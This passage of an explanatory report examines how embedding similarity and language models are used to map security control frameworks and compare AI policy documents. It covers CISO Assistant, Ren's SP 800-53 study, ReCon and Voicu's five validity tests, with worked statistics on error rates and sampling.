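2. An embedding model computes an embedding of each text, which has 768 numbers in the model that Smimite recommends, all-mpnet-base-v2.
3. The program computes the cosine similarity of every pair.
4. It labels a pair "equal" at 0.85 or above and "intersect" (overlap) from 0.50 up to 0.85. Below 0.50 it records no relationship.

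This usually takes seconds or minutes, and the same input always gives the same output. Smimite values this consistency for audits because nobody has to explain why a mapping changed between runs. It also means the engine repeats its mistakes on every run.

The other engine prompts a language model with one pair of controls at a time. The model runs on the user's own computer and labels each pair "equal", "intersect" or "no relationship", with an explanation and a confidence score. A typical pair of frameworks took about 30 hours on an M4 Mac and sometimes more than 72 hours on older machines. Some runs took several days and still produced poor mappings, and Smimite calls the method impractical for production.

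Those run times are weak evidence about language models in general, because the developers used small models on single computers. A hosted service can process many pairs at once with a much larger model. Among the models the developers tested, some with three or four billion parameters did better than others with seven billion or more.

The developers also tried a hybrid, in which they included the similarity score in the prompt and asked the model whether the score matched its own analysis. This helps find pairs on which the two methods disagree. But agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model was given the score before it answered.

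Smimite reports that adding the parent headings improved matching significantly. "Maintain an inventory" could refer to almost anything, but under "Asset Management" its subject is much clearer. Adding headings can also raise the similarity between requirements with different duties, because requirements filed under similar headings now share those words. Smimite does not discuss this possible drawback.

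Smimite recommends running the embedding engine first, then using the language model on interesting subsets, and finally having experts check the results in a spreadsheet. Smimite calls this human review essential and says the tools eliminate 90% of the obvious non-matches. The article contains no precision, recall or agreement figures for either engine, so a user can't tell how many wrong rows to expect.

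### What cosine similarity measures

Cosine similarity treats two lists of numbers, **a** and **b**, as arrows and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

cos(**a**, **b**) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (|**a**| × |**b**|)

Here |**a**| is the length of the arrow, √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²). For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 12 + 12 = 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24 ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. The similarity is 1 for arrows in the same direction and 0 for arrows at right angles.

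The formula gives the same score when **a** and **b** are swapped, so the score can't be used to distinguish "subset" from "superset". CISO Assistant's embedding engine has neither label, so it labels every such pair "equal", "intersect" or "no relationship". Smimite acknowledges that the engine can't reason about relation types and that the choice of thresholds is "somewhat arbitrary".

A table made from symmetric scores can still give different matches in each direction if the tool keeps only the best match for each requirement. For example, B may be the best match for A while C is the best match for B. This difference depends on what else the frameworks contain and doesn't indicate which requirement is stricter.

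### Two pairs that mislead a similarity score

Two versions of a control in NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, have nearly the same wording but different requirements. Ren (2025) quotes both in *Comparing and Contrasting Security Standards Using Large Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Chicago. The 2005 version requires a system to tell users, when they log on, the date and time of their last logon and the number of failed attempts since then. The 2020 version requires only the date and time.

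The simplest way to turn these two texts into numbers is to count their words. The table below omits small words such as "the" and "of", and treats "notify" and "notifies" as one word.

| Word | Count in 2005 version | Count in 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| logon | 4 | 2 |
| successful | 2 | 1 |
| last | 2 | 1 |
| notify, user, system, date, time | 1 each | 1 each |
| information, number, unsuccessful, attempts | 1 each | 0 |

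The products add up to 8 + 2 + 2 + 5 = 17, and the two lengths are √33 and √11, so the similarity is 17 ÷ (√33 × √11), or about 0.89. If a mapper labels the pair "equal", an organization that meets the 2020 version will appear to meet the 2005 version too. But its users won't see the count of failed attempts, which could have warned them that someone was guessing their password.

An invented pair shows the opposite problem:

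- *Every payment needs the approval of someone other than the person who requested it.*
- *Initiating and authorizing a disbursement are tasks for two different individuals.*

Both sentences impose the same duty, but they have no word in common, so their similarity by word count is 0.

Embeddings handle the payment pair much better, because the model learns in training that "payment" and "disbursement" occur in similar contexts. Whether the pair would reach 0.85 depends on the model. Embeddings help less with the logon pair, since the two texts share their subject and most of their content. A team that lowers the threshold to catch more pairs like the payment one will also label more pairs like the logon one "equal". Evaluators can test a mapping tool for this weakness with minimal pairs, which share most of their words but differ in one decisive point.

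Similarity scores are more useful for narrowing a search. Sahu and Speretta used weighted word counts to suggest which families of SP 800-53 controls suit an organization's security documents. *SMSI* (2026), a paper on automated threat modelling, cites their work as evidence that text similarity can support people who select controls but not replace them.

#### An error rate for links made by threshold

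*AppSec Core* (2026), which presents a catalogue of software security objectives, includes one of the few published error rates for this method. Its author used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an embedding model that CISO Assistant also offers, to compare 4,935 passages from 31 sources with the elements of the catalogue. The program recorded a link whenever the similarity exceeded about 0.41, which produced 18,673 links.

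The author then checked 30 of the links to objectives and judged 63% of them wrong. In a sample of 30 curated mappings, which scripts had drafted, the author judged 17% wrong, but may have been more lenient because he or she had already reviewed those mappings. Because the samples are small, the true error rates could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 78% for the links and from 7% to 34% for the curated mappings. CISO Assistant uses a stricter threshold of 0.50, so its engine would discard some of the weak links included in this check.

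The author treated the links only as candidates. Used this way, they revealed that the catalogue had no objective for output encoding, which stops a web page from running an attacker's text as code. A group of 69 items on this topic, from five sources, had only weak similarity to everything in the catalogue. The author added an objective to cover it.

### Claude in place of embeddings

intuitem has since written instructions for making mappings without embeddings. In intuitem's *Mapping Builder*, Anthropic's model Claude does the matching, because embedding models "systematically over-match on shared jargon". Claude first reads only the section headings and lists, for each section of the source framework, the one to three target sections most likely to contain matches. The user checks this list. Claude then reads the requirements in those sections and gives each match a relation, a strength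 score and a one-sentence reason.

This version has four labels, including "subset" and "superset", and uses "equal" only for obligations that are interchangeable in an audit. A script produces the reverse mapping by swapping "subset" and "superset". This removes the symmetry problem, provided that Claude's original label was right.

The review step is weaker on this point. The strength score, from 0 to 10, measures confidence that the two requirements are related, not that the label is right. The user reviews every row that scores 6 or less and every row where the choice between "equal" and "intersect" was close. The logon pair is obviously related, so it could score 10. If Claude also labelled it "equal" and did not find the choice close, neither rule would select it for review, although it would still appear in the full review file.

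Each row of the finished file holds two identifiers, the relation, the strength and the reason. The row format shows no field for how the row was made or whether an expert approved it, both of which NIST asks for in its August draft. As a quality check, intuitem suggests comparing a new mapping with a published one for the same two frameworks, if one exists. That measures agreement with the published mapping, including any errors in it, and intuitem gives no error rate for this method either.

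### Revisions of one catalogue

Ren's thesis reports figures for matching controls in the current version of SP 800-53, Revision 5, with those in four earlier versions. This task favours text similarity because when NIST revises a control, it usually keeps the subject and often keeps the identifier and much of the text. Shared wording is therefore a good sign that two controls match.

Ren first used an embedding model, bge-base-en, to find the closest controls in the other version. The program ranked the candidates for each control and cut the list where the score dropped by at least 0.02, rather than applying one threshold to all scores. Where there was no such drop, it used a statistical method to look for a less obvious break. For 254 of the 298 controls in Revision 5, this left a single match in Revision 4, and 232 of these matches had the same identifier. The results were much less clear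 for controls without a real counterpart. In the worst case, one control in Revision 4 matched 296 of the 298 in Revision 5.

Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, then compared each control with its matches, labeled the relation as "agrees", "subset", "superset", "disagrees" or "incomparable", and explained the differences. Ren instructed it to choose "incomparable" if it was less than 95% confident. Ren checked the answers for Revision 4 against NIST's official list of changes. No such list exists for the older versions, so Ren drew samples of 20 and judged the answers by reading the controls.

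| Version compared with Revision 5 | Answers checked | Correct | Right explanation, wrong label | Left out important changes | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision 4 (2013) | 298 | 250 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Revision 3 (2010) | 20 | 14 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Revision 2 (2007) | 20 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Original (2005) | 20 | 11 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

For Revision 4, 84% of the answers were fully correct, compared with 34 out of 60 (57%) for the three older versions combined. The samples are small, and Ren drew them evenly across the labels, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable. They still suggest that the task becomes harder as the texts differ more. Requirements from different publishers share less wording than any of these versions, but Ren leaves that comparison to future work.

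For the logon pair, the model correctly identified the number of failed attempts as an extra requirement in the 2005 version and labelled the 2020 version a subset. Ren found no invented details in any of the answers. When the explanation was right but the label wrong, the model had typically identified one text as containing more and then labelled that same text the subset. A person who read the explanation would catch this error, but software that imports only the label would not.

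A fixed threshold on the embedding scores would have been a poor guide. Revision 5 controls had an average similarity of 0.900 to their best match in the 2005 version. A cutoff of 0.85 would probably have labelled most of these pairs "equal", but Llama labelled only 8 of the 298 comparisons "agrees". CISO Assistant recommends a different embedding model, and the same score can mean different things in different models, so a threshold also needs retesting whenever the model changes.

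#### Omissions and a disputed label

The model described small edits well but often summarized large ones too loosely. For the control on incident response policy, NIST's list of changes includes a new duty to put a specific official in charge of the policy. The model's answer mentioned consistency with the law and updates after certain events, but not the official. A team that relied on the answer to update its program could easily miss that duty.

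Ren attributes most of the incorrect answers to overly literal reading. In one example, about damage from water leaks, the 2005 control requires master shutoff valves that work, are accessible and are known to key staff. The 2020 control accepts "master shutoff or isolation valves", and its discussion section says it primarily applies to places such as data centres. The model treated that remark as a limit on the control and labelled the 2020 version a subset. Ren marks this as wrong because the newer text covers everything in the older one and adds detail.

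The label is defensible, however, if the controls are compared by what they demand, a reason the model did not give. An organization with working master valves meets both versions, while one with only isolation valves meets just the newer one. NIST's pair of TLS controls has the same ambiguity. The prompt did not resolve it, because it defined "superset" by which text was broader or more detailed, not by whether meeting one control was enough to meet the other.

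Ren acknowledges that the coding of answers is partly subjective and that NIST's change list may have been in the model's training data. But memory of the list can't account for everything the model got right. In at least one case, a control on failed logons, its answer included two suggestions from the new discussion section that the official summary does not mention: using a CAPTCHA and restricting logons to certain internet addresses.

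### Judging policies against a paywalled standard

Anyone can download SP 800-53 and paste it into a prompt, but ISO sells its standards, which makes many of the most common crosswalks harder to produce and check. A team without a licensed copy may have only the titles of the controls, a paraphrase, or whatever a language model learned from public discussion of the standard. According to CISO Assistant's *+134 frameworks included and support for custom ones*, intuitem offers to add a missing framework to its tool for free only if the standard is open and free.

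*ReCon* (Negi, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models can work from such prior knowledge. The models judged whether an organization's security policies conform to each of the 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27002:2022, a catalogue of guidance that accompanies ISO/IEC 27001. This task differs from drawing up a crosswalk, but both require deciding whether one text covers what another specifies. The policies and controls have different authors, so shared wording helps less than in Ren's study.

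Negi and colleagues tested eight open-weight models that run on an ordinary processor. Three certified auditors each supplied a set of real policies and their own verdicts on 93 controls. All 93 controls conformed in one set, 55 in another, and 21 in the third. For each control, a program retrieved the five most relevant policy passages, and a model had to answer "conformity" or "non-conformity" with a reason. The models were tested with 12 retrieval setups, which produced 26,784 judgments in total.

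Their main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of conforming controls that the model labeled as conforming and the share of non-conforming controls that it labeled as gaps. Random guessing scores 50% on average.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 8 | 75.0% | 0.528 |
| Granite 4.1 | 3 | 73.4% | 0.458 |
| Granite 3.3 | 8 | 68.0% | 0.398 |
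| Llama 3.2 | 3 | 64.4% | 0.308 |
| Phi-4 | 14 | 59.9% | 0.163 |
| Mistral | 7 | 54.6% | 0.109 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 54.3% | 0.069 |
| Gemma 3n | about 2 | 52.4% | 0.038 |

Raw agreement with the auditors looks better, at 80.6% for the larger Granite 4.1 with its best retrieval setup and 65.6% for Mistral. But 169 of the auditors' 279 verdicts were "conformity", so a program that always gave that answer would agree with them 60.6% of the time.

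The larger Granite 4.1, the best model in the test, had a balanced accuracy of 75.0% and a kappa of 0.528. Combined with the share of conforming controls, these scores imply, as a rough estimate, that it recognized about 92% of the conforming controls but only about 58% of the gaps, so it passed roughly four in ten requirements that an auditor had failed. All eight models are small by current standards, so the results don't show how a leading commercial model would do.

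The model that recalled the most of a standard was not the best at applying it. In an earlier test by Negi, Jain and Shukla, Phi-4 recalled 83% of the guidance in ISO/IEC 27002, the highest share of any model chosen for *ReCon*, while the larger Granite 4.1 recalled 78%. Yet Phi-4 was far worse than Granite 4.1 at judging policies.

However, *ReCon* does not cleanly test prior knowledge. Negi and colleagues describe the method as working without the ISO document, but they mention in their error analysis that the prompt included the text of the requirement. Several models confused that text with the policy. For example, Gemma 3n answered that a policy covered data masking, the replacement of sensitive data with dummy values, when only the requirement mentioned it. Putting the standard into the prompt therefore creates a risk that a weak model will cite the requirement as proof that the organization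 meets it.

The models' confidence scores did not help find such errors. In the answers that Negi and colleagues examined, the score was typically 30 for "non-conformity" and 90 or 95 for "conformity", so it added no information beyond the verdict. Gemma 3 gave a score of 65 to both a right answer and a wrong one. The missed gaps, which are the errors that matter most here, were among the high-scoring rows, as Matcha's false pairs were in the circular economy track.

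A reviewer also needs the standard itself, because checking a doubtful row means reading the exact text of the requirement in the right edition. Text that a model reproduces from memory may mix an old edition with the current one or fill gaps with wording typical of similar standards. NIST advises users to confirm that reference data reflects the latest published version before they analyse it with AI, which for ISO/IEC 27002 requires buying a copy.

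## Mapping AI security controls to a risk model: five validity tests

Ren and Negi and colleagues compared a model's answers with human answers and counted the matches. Voicu (2026) added four other tests in *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*. The article appeared in July on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association that publishes security guidance. In the experiment, a language model sorted 20 AI security controls into the categories of a risk model. The language model agreed closely with a human expert, but mostly failed to separate controls that use similar terms but have different functions.

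### Sorting controls by what they do

The 20 controls came from CSA's AI Controls Matrix (AICM), a catalogue for organizations that build or use AI. Voicu used version 1.0.2, which has 243 controls. The current version, 1.1, has 247 controls in 18 domains, according to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026). AICM groups its controls by subject, such as model security, logging or auditing.

The target was FAIR-CAM, a companion to a method for estimating information risk in numbers. The FAIR Institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM)* (2025) groups controls by how they affect losses, in three domains:

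- *Loss event controls* act on losses directly, by preventing, detecting or responding to harmful events.
- *Variance management controls* keep other controls in working order.
- *Decision support controls* help people make decisions that fit the organization's goals.

One of the institute's examples involves all three. A company often forgets to change access rights when staff leave or switch jobs. The access restrictions are a loss event control, because they keep people out. The audits that discover outdated rights are variance management. The policy that requires managers to update the rights and the incentives to follow it are decision support. The policy is clear and the managers know about it, but nothing rewards them for complying, so the outdated rights persist.

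The example also covers a policy on the security of a training pipeline, the chain of code, data and machines that produces an AI model. Such a policy sets out what staff should do. It doesn't block attackers itself, and it reduces losses only if people follow it. FAIR-CAM therefore lists policies under "Defined Expectations", a decision support function, which Voicu calls governance. AICM files the same policy under model security. A classifier that labels it "prevention" has classified it by its subject instead of its role.

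A wrong label would distort a risk calculation, because FAIR-CAM measures each function in its own unit. It measures resistance, the function of withstanding an attack, as the probability that the control succeeds. It measures threat intelligence as the time between a change in the threats and the organization learning of it. If a model labels a threat assessment as resistance, an analyst will enter a probability of stopping attacks for a control that stops none by itself.

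Real controls are harder to classify than the policy example. The pipeline control in version 1.1, MDS-01, calls for technical measures as well as policies. For this control, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommends multi-factor authentication and restricted access. FAIR-CAM classifies authentication and privilege restrictions as resistance. A mapper who can choose only one domain therefore has to ignore part of MDS-01.

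### The five tests

Voicu borrows the approach from psychometrics, the measurement of traits such as intelligence, where researchers also have no known correct answers to check their results against. Each test targets a kind of error that the others can miss. Organizations set their own pass marks, which should be stricter for a mapping used in a board report than for an internal inventory.

| Test | Comparison | Result | Verdict |
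|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Model and human expert | Kappa 0.847 | Pass |
| Consistency | Model's labels and the rules of FAIR-CAM | 82 rules, no violations | Pass |
| Convergent validity | Model and a route through a third framework | 7 of 11 agree | Fail |
| Adversarial discrimination | Two controls with similar wording and different roles | 3 of 8 pairs correct | Fail |
| Stability and sensitivity | Labels before and after rewording | 79% stable under paraphrase, all changes of meaning detected | Marginal |

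#### Valid paths

The consistency test is fully automatic: a program checks that every category the model names exists and sits under the right parent. For example, it would reject an answer that placed "resistance" under variance management. The check is worth the small effort because models sometimes invent plausible categories that a human reader overlooks. But it accepts any real category, even the wrong one, so a threat assessment filed under "loss event, prevention, resistance" would pass.

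*PrivDev* (2026), which maps types of personal data to a privacy vocabulary, reports a similar result. Automatic rules found no violations in 118 policies, while another check flagged 10 of 79 mappings for revision.

#### An independent route

For the convergent test, Voicu followed published crosswalks from AICM to the CIS Controls, a popular list of security practices, and from there to FAIR-CAM. Only 11 of the 20 controls could be traced this way, and the model agreed with the crosswalks on 7 of them (kappa 0.463). Voicu attributes the four disagreements to ambiguity in how the crosswalks interpret a control, but the model or an entry in either crosswalk could equally have been wrong.

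The second link required a good deal of interpretation, according to the people who made it. Volunteers led by Jack Jones, the creator of FAIR-CAM, worked through hundreds of controls in several frameworks. In the FAIR Institute's *Mapping FAIR-CAM to Cybersecurity Frameworks*, team members explain that the controls were not written with effects on risk in mind. The institute's *Mapping the CIS Controls to FAIR-CAM for Risk-Based Compliance* adds that the team had to map many controls to several functions because the controls were described broadly. A model and a crosswalk can therefore name different functions for the same control and both be right.

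The team also found that the CIS Controls don't specifically cover sources of threat intelligence. The independent route is therefore likely to be weakest for controls that assess threats, which are the controls the model did worst on.

#### Minimal pairs

Voicu tested whether the model could distinguish controls that assess a threat from controls that resist it, using eight minimal pairs with similar wording but one decisive difference. The model got three of the eight pairs right.

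Two controls in version 1.1 of AICM are close to such a pair, although the study may not have used them. MDS-06 calls for measures to "assess adversarial threats specific to each AI model", and MDS-07 calls for "Model Hardening to mitigate relevant adversarial attacks". Both begin with nearly the same phrase about defining, implementing and evaluating processes and technical measures, but MDS-06 produces knowledge about attacks and only MDS-07 makes the model harder to attack.

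Three correct pairs out of eight is about what guessing would produce. A program that flipped a coin between "assess" and "resist" for every control would label both members of a pair correctly a quarter of the time, or two pairs in eight on average. It would get three or more pairs right about a third of the time.

#### Paraphrases and changes of meaning

To test whether the model's labels were stable, Voicu reworded controls without changing what they require. For example, "Establish governance policies supported by leadership" became "set up a governance programme backed by leadership". The model gave the reworded control the same label in 79% of cases, with a reported interval of 67% to 92%.

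Voicu tested sensitivity by changing a control's meaning and checking whether the label also changed, which it did every time. In the published example, a control to "establish policies and procedures for an information governance program" becomes one to "implement automated configuration scanning to enforce governance baselines". Voicu attributes the shift in role to a single verb, but the two descriptions share only the word "governance", so a model could detect the change without understanding the roles.

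### How high agreement and failed minimal pairs fit together

The two results come from different sets of texts. The 20 controls were actual AICM controls, and for many of them the subject is a good guide to the role. The eight pairs came from the one boundary where the subject isn't a good guide to the role.

Suppose a catalogue has 200 controls, of which 20 lie on the boundary between assessing and resisting threats, half on each side. A model labels 171 of the other 180 correctly (95%). It gives all 20 boundary controls the same label, which is right for ten of them, so it labels 181 of the 200 correctly (90.5%). A random sample of 20 controls would contain about two from the boundary. An expert who checked that sample would typically find two errors and a high kappa, even though the model cannot distinguish assessing from resisting threats in the boundary controls.

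The word-count method used earlier for the logon controls shows which cues such a model might be using. The table applies it to three pairs, again leaving out small words.

| Pair | Same role? | Similarity by word count |
|---|---|---|
| Governance policies and their paraphrase | Yes | 0.40 |
| Governance program and automated scanning | No | 0.15 |
| MDS-06 and MDS-07 | No | 0.64 |

The two AICM controls with different roles are more similar in wording than the two descriptions of the same governance control. A classifier that relied heavily on shared words would detect edits like the automated scanning one, classify some paraphrases differently from the originals, and fail most minimal pairs. Voicu's model did all three. Surface similarity is therefore a likely cause, although a language model uses far more information than word counts.

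Ambiguity in the controls may explain part of the failure. CSA's guidance for MDS-06 includes attack tests on the model, and its guidance for MDS-07 also recommends regular evaluation against known attacks. FAIR-CAM lists attack and penetration testing as a way of monitoring controls. If some of the eight pairs were similarly ambiguous, a human might have missed the difference too. Voicu writes that human reviewers would see it immediately but reports no human results on the pairs.

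A larger experiment in linguistics, the field from which Voicu took the technique, also found high agreement but missed cases. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used 348 pairs of English sentences from a published test, where one sentence in each pair is supposed to be better. Native speakers did not support the intended answer for 19 pairs. A panel of language models agreed with the majority of speakers on 94.9% of all pairs. But models that had to pick the better sentence found only 9% to 20% of the 19 bad pairs, while a single human judge found 47%. The gap was smaller in Quebec French, where the panel did about as well as one judge.

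### One expert and three runs of one model

Voicu reports a second, higher agreement figure for the 20 controls, a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.924 among four raters. Three of the four were runs of the same model. In describing the method, Voicu treats the model as one rater among several.

The article doesn't include the individual labels, but both kappas are consistent with the model giving identical labels in all three runs and differing from the expert on 2 of the 20 controls. Chance agreement would then be about 0.345, assuming the controls are spread fairly evenly over the three domains.

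- The model and the expert agree on 18 of 20 controls, or 0.90. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.345) ÷ (1 − 0.345), or 0.847.
- Four raters form six pairs. On 18 controls all six pairs agree, and on the other two only the three pairs of model runs agree. Average agreement is (18 × 1 + 2 × 0.5) ÷ 20, or 0.95. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.345) ÷ (1 − 0.345), or 0.924.

On this reconstruction, the rise from 0.847 to 0.924 comes entirely from agreement between the model's own runs. Ten identical runs would raise the figure to about 0.97 without resolving either of the model's disagreements with the expert. Repeated runs show whether the model is consistent, but the 0.847 figure is the relevant one for accuracy.

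Raters from different companies would be somewhat more independent. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared one person's classification of software defects with the consensus of four models from four vendors. It found a kappa of 0.80 but describes this result as no substitute for agreement among humans.

The tests also use few items. The table gives exact 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of true rates consistent with each result if the items were a random sample.

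| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the expert, as reconstructed: 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| Agreement with the independent route: 7 of 11 | 64% | 31% to 89% |
| Minimal pairs: 3 of 8 | 38% | 9% to 76% |

The minimal-pair result is good evidence of a weakness but poor evidence of its size, because it is compatible with a model that nearly always fails and with one that is right three times in four. Voicu identifies the classifier only as a language model with a structured prompt, so the results also can't be attributed to a particular model.

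### Human agreement as a ceiling

Voicu defends a kappa of 0.847 by arguing that a model should be expected to agree with humans only as well as humans agree with each other. If three analysts reach only 0.65 on a task, the task is ambiguous, and requiring 0.90 sets a standard that no analyst meets.

Experts often disagree on similar material. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), human assessors rated security controls in AI projects on a scale from 0 to 3 and gave the same rating in 60% of cases. Kappa was 0.58 with partial credit for near misses. The assessors repeatedly disagreed about vulnerability scans that a project's documents described but its software did not enforce, which resembles FAIR-CAM's distinction between policy and prevention. Agreement was lower in *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025),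 where two researchers graded models' answers to security questions with kappas of 0.41 and 0.42.

The argument is sound in principle, but the experiment had only one expert, so it could not measure the ceiling set by how well experts agree with each other. Voicu notes that 0.847 exceeds what many expert panels achieve on ambiguous tasks, but those panels judged other material, and these 20 controls may have been easier. Having a second expert label the same 20 controls would have settled the question with little extra work.

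Low agreement between human analysts also doesn't make a mapping safe to use. If two analysts disagree about a third of the rows, a model that matches each of them as well as they match each other is as good as a human, but the company still doesn't know what the disputed rows mean for its audit. Those rows need a discussion and a written reason, whether a person or a model drafted them.

The choice of agreement statistic can matter as much as the number of raters. Nine people reviewed mappings in *PrivDev*, and their raw agreement was 0.721. Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.877, and *PrivDev* warns that the measures "disagree sharply on the same data". A team should choose its measure before it sees the results.

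### Larger studies

Nobody appears to have published a replication of Voicu's experiment. The closest larger check is a version of the convergent test in *AppSec Core*, the catalogue of software security objectives. For each task in its framework for secure software development, NIST lists related items in other standards. If the catalogue's mappings are sound, a task and its related item should often map to the same objective.

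Among 138 such pairs, the two items had the same main objective in 42.8% of cases. Randomly shuffling the related items within each source lowered the figure to 8.7%. This baseline is a useful addition to Voicu's method because it shows how much agreement a meaningless mapping would produce. On a looser measure, which only required both items to fall in the same broad area, shuffled pairs passed more than 97% of the time, so a high score on that measure would not be evidence of a good mapping.

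Links made by similarity threshold did much worse than the curated mappings. Both items in a pair had the same closest objective in 19.7% of 142 pairs from NIST's references and 10.0% of 5,652 pairs from the Secure Controls Framework. These tests use far more data than Voicu's, but they still measure agreement between mappings, not correctness. One person curated the catalogue, and according to the paper, the most important next step is an independent review that includes a measure of agreement.

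CSA's own mappings could support a bigger test. According to Bregkou, version 1.1 of AICM comes with mappings to five AI frameworks or groups of frameworks, and each mapping marks all 247 controls as having no gap, a partial gap or a full gap. A model's answers could be compared with these 1,235 judgments. The comparison would not test mapping to FAIR-CAM categories, and future models may be trained on the published answers.

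### Building a check sample

Voicu recommends that teams check a mapping by having a qualified analyst independently classify 20 to 30 controls covering all source and target categories. The sample is stratified, meaning the checker divides the controls into groups and draws some from each so that rare categories are included.

AICM has 18 domains and FAIR-CAM has three, which makes up to 54 combinations. Thirty rows can't represent them all, so the checker has to merge some. A workable procedure has six steps.

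1. Count the rows in each combination of source domain and assigned category, and merge similar domains until there are perhaps three to six groups.
2. Give every group a minimum number of rows, and add more where an error would cost most. In an ordinary crosswalk, those are the rows labelled "equal".
3. Draw the rows at random within each group and record the random seed, so that someone else can repeat the draw.
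4. Have an expert label the rows from the source documents, without seeing the model's answers.
5. Have another expert do the same, which measures the human ceiling.
6. Weight the error rate of each group by its share of the whole table.

The last step is easy to forget. Suppose a model has sorted all 247 controls and a team checks 10 rows from each FAIR-CAM domain:

| Model's label | Rows in the table | Rows checked | Errors |
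|---|---|---|---|
| Loss event | 150 | 10 | 0 |
| Decision support | 70 | 10 | 1 |
| Variance management | 27 | 10 | 4 |

The weighted estimate of the error rate is (150 × 0 + 70 × 0.1 + 27 × 0.4) ÷ 247, or about 7%. The raw rate is 17%, or five errors in 30 rows, because the group with the most errors is the smallest but makes up a third of the sample. The team also learns where to look next, although ten rows per group give only rough figures. Four errors in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 74%, and none in ten with a rate of up to 31%.

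### What 30 checked rows can establish

A simple random sample of 30 rows is easier to interpret. The exact 95% intervals for the error rate of the whole table are as follows:

| Errors found in 30 rows | Observed error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 12% |
| 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 17% |
| 3 | 10% | 2% to 27% |
| 6 | 20% | 8% to 39% |

A random sample of 30 rows is enough to detect a very bad mapping. If a third of the table were wrong, the checker would expect about ten errors and almost never find fewer than three. A sample without errors therefore rules out an error rate of one in three, but it can't show that the rate is as low as one in a hundred. A table of 247 rows could still have 26 wrong rows when the sample has none. If 5% of a large table is wrong, 30 random rows will contain no errors about 21% of the time.

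More precision requires checking many more rows. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* used samples of 237 and 365 answers to get a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence. The standard formula gives a sample of about 151 rows for the same margin in a 247-row table, which is so much of the table that a team might as well check all of it. A 10,000-row table requires about 370.

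These figures cover only existing rows. Every control in Voicu's task received a label, but an ordinary crosswalk can also be missing rows. To estimate recall, the checker has to pick requirements from the source framework, search the target framework for their counterparts, and see whether the crosswalk includes those pairs.

A random sample also provides little evidence about a rare confusion. If 20 of 247 controls lie on the boundary between assessing and resisting threats, 30 random rows will include two or three of them on average, and none about 7% of the time. Minimal pairs all test that boundary, but eight pairs are too few to measure how often a model fails. With 50 pairs and 19 correct, about the same success rate as in Voicu's test, the 95% interval would narrow to roughly 25% to 53%.

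## Comparing AI policy documents: model scores and human judgments

Policy analysts also use language models on whole documents, such as laws, national strategies and research agendas, to find out how far two governments' plans agree or which risks a thousand legal texts address. A single label may represent fifty pages of text, which makes errors harder to spot than in a crosswalk of short requirements. One of the two main projects of this kind used five models to compare ten documents in detail, and the other used one model to classify about a thousand.

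### Five models and an activity map

The smaller project comes from Japan's AI Safety Institute. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) compares documents in four steps, using the institute's Activity Map on AI Safety. The map lists 15 kinds of activity, including safety evaluation, incident reporting, data quality and education.

1. A model extracts "activity items" from each document. An item is an action by a specific actor, with a page number and a supporting quotation.
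2. The model assigns each item to exactly one of the 15 categories.
3. For each category, a model summarizes what each document contains and writes a short comparison.
4. The same model gives the two documents a similarity score for that category, from 0 (almost entirely different) to 5 (almost identical). A 3 means partial overlap. If either document has no item in the category, the score must be 0.

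ChatGPT-5.2 carried out the first two steps once, and the researchers then held its output fixed. Five open-weight models did the rest: Mistral Large 3, Qwen3 Next, Gemma 3, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron Nano 3. They compared the anchor document, the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, with nine others, including South Korea's AI law, a guide from the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN and two White House policies. Each model scored 15 categories for each of the nine pairs, giving 675 scores in total.

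Assigning each item to only one category can create differences that the documents don't contain. In one of the published examples, the UK institute describes under the heading "International protocols" how it turns research into standards and brings international actors together around them. ChatGPT-5.2 filed this under policy and governance frameworks, although it could also fit under international coordination. If it filed a similar passage from another document under international coordination, the two documents would look less alike in both categories than they are. All five models' scores would reflect the same error, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it. Semitsu and colleagues say they did not evaluate these first two steps.

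### Where the models disagreed

All the models had the same prompts and settings, so differences in the scores come mainly from the choice of model. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 disagreed with each other comparatively strongly, and Nemotron's scores tended to be further from the rest. Among the document pairs, the comparison with a Canadian research programme's annual review stood out because the models' scores varied widely on information sharing, security, inclusive access, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

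Content authentication (watermarks and other ways of identifying AI-generated material) had low average scores and large disagreements. Semitsu and colleagues suggest that the concept may be ambiguous or technically contested in the models' training data. A simpler explanation is that the models differed in how they scored a category with little content to compare. Some may have followed the rule about zeros strictly, while others gave a point or two for loosely related material.

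Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models or taking a majority vote. This would reduce the effect of any one model's tendencies, but it would not correct a mistake that most of the models share or one that ChatGPT-5.2 made before those models started.

### Three experts on two pairs

Three AI safety researchers scored two of the pairs, which compared the UK agenda with two White House documents: the 2023 order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI and the 2025 action plan. They worked from the extracted items and the models' summaries and comparisons, so their scores test only the last step. If an extracted item was invented, it could have misled both the researchers and the models.

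The table gives the three experts' scores for five of the 15 categories, and their average over all 15.

| Category | UK agenda and 2023 order | UK agenda and 2025 plan |
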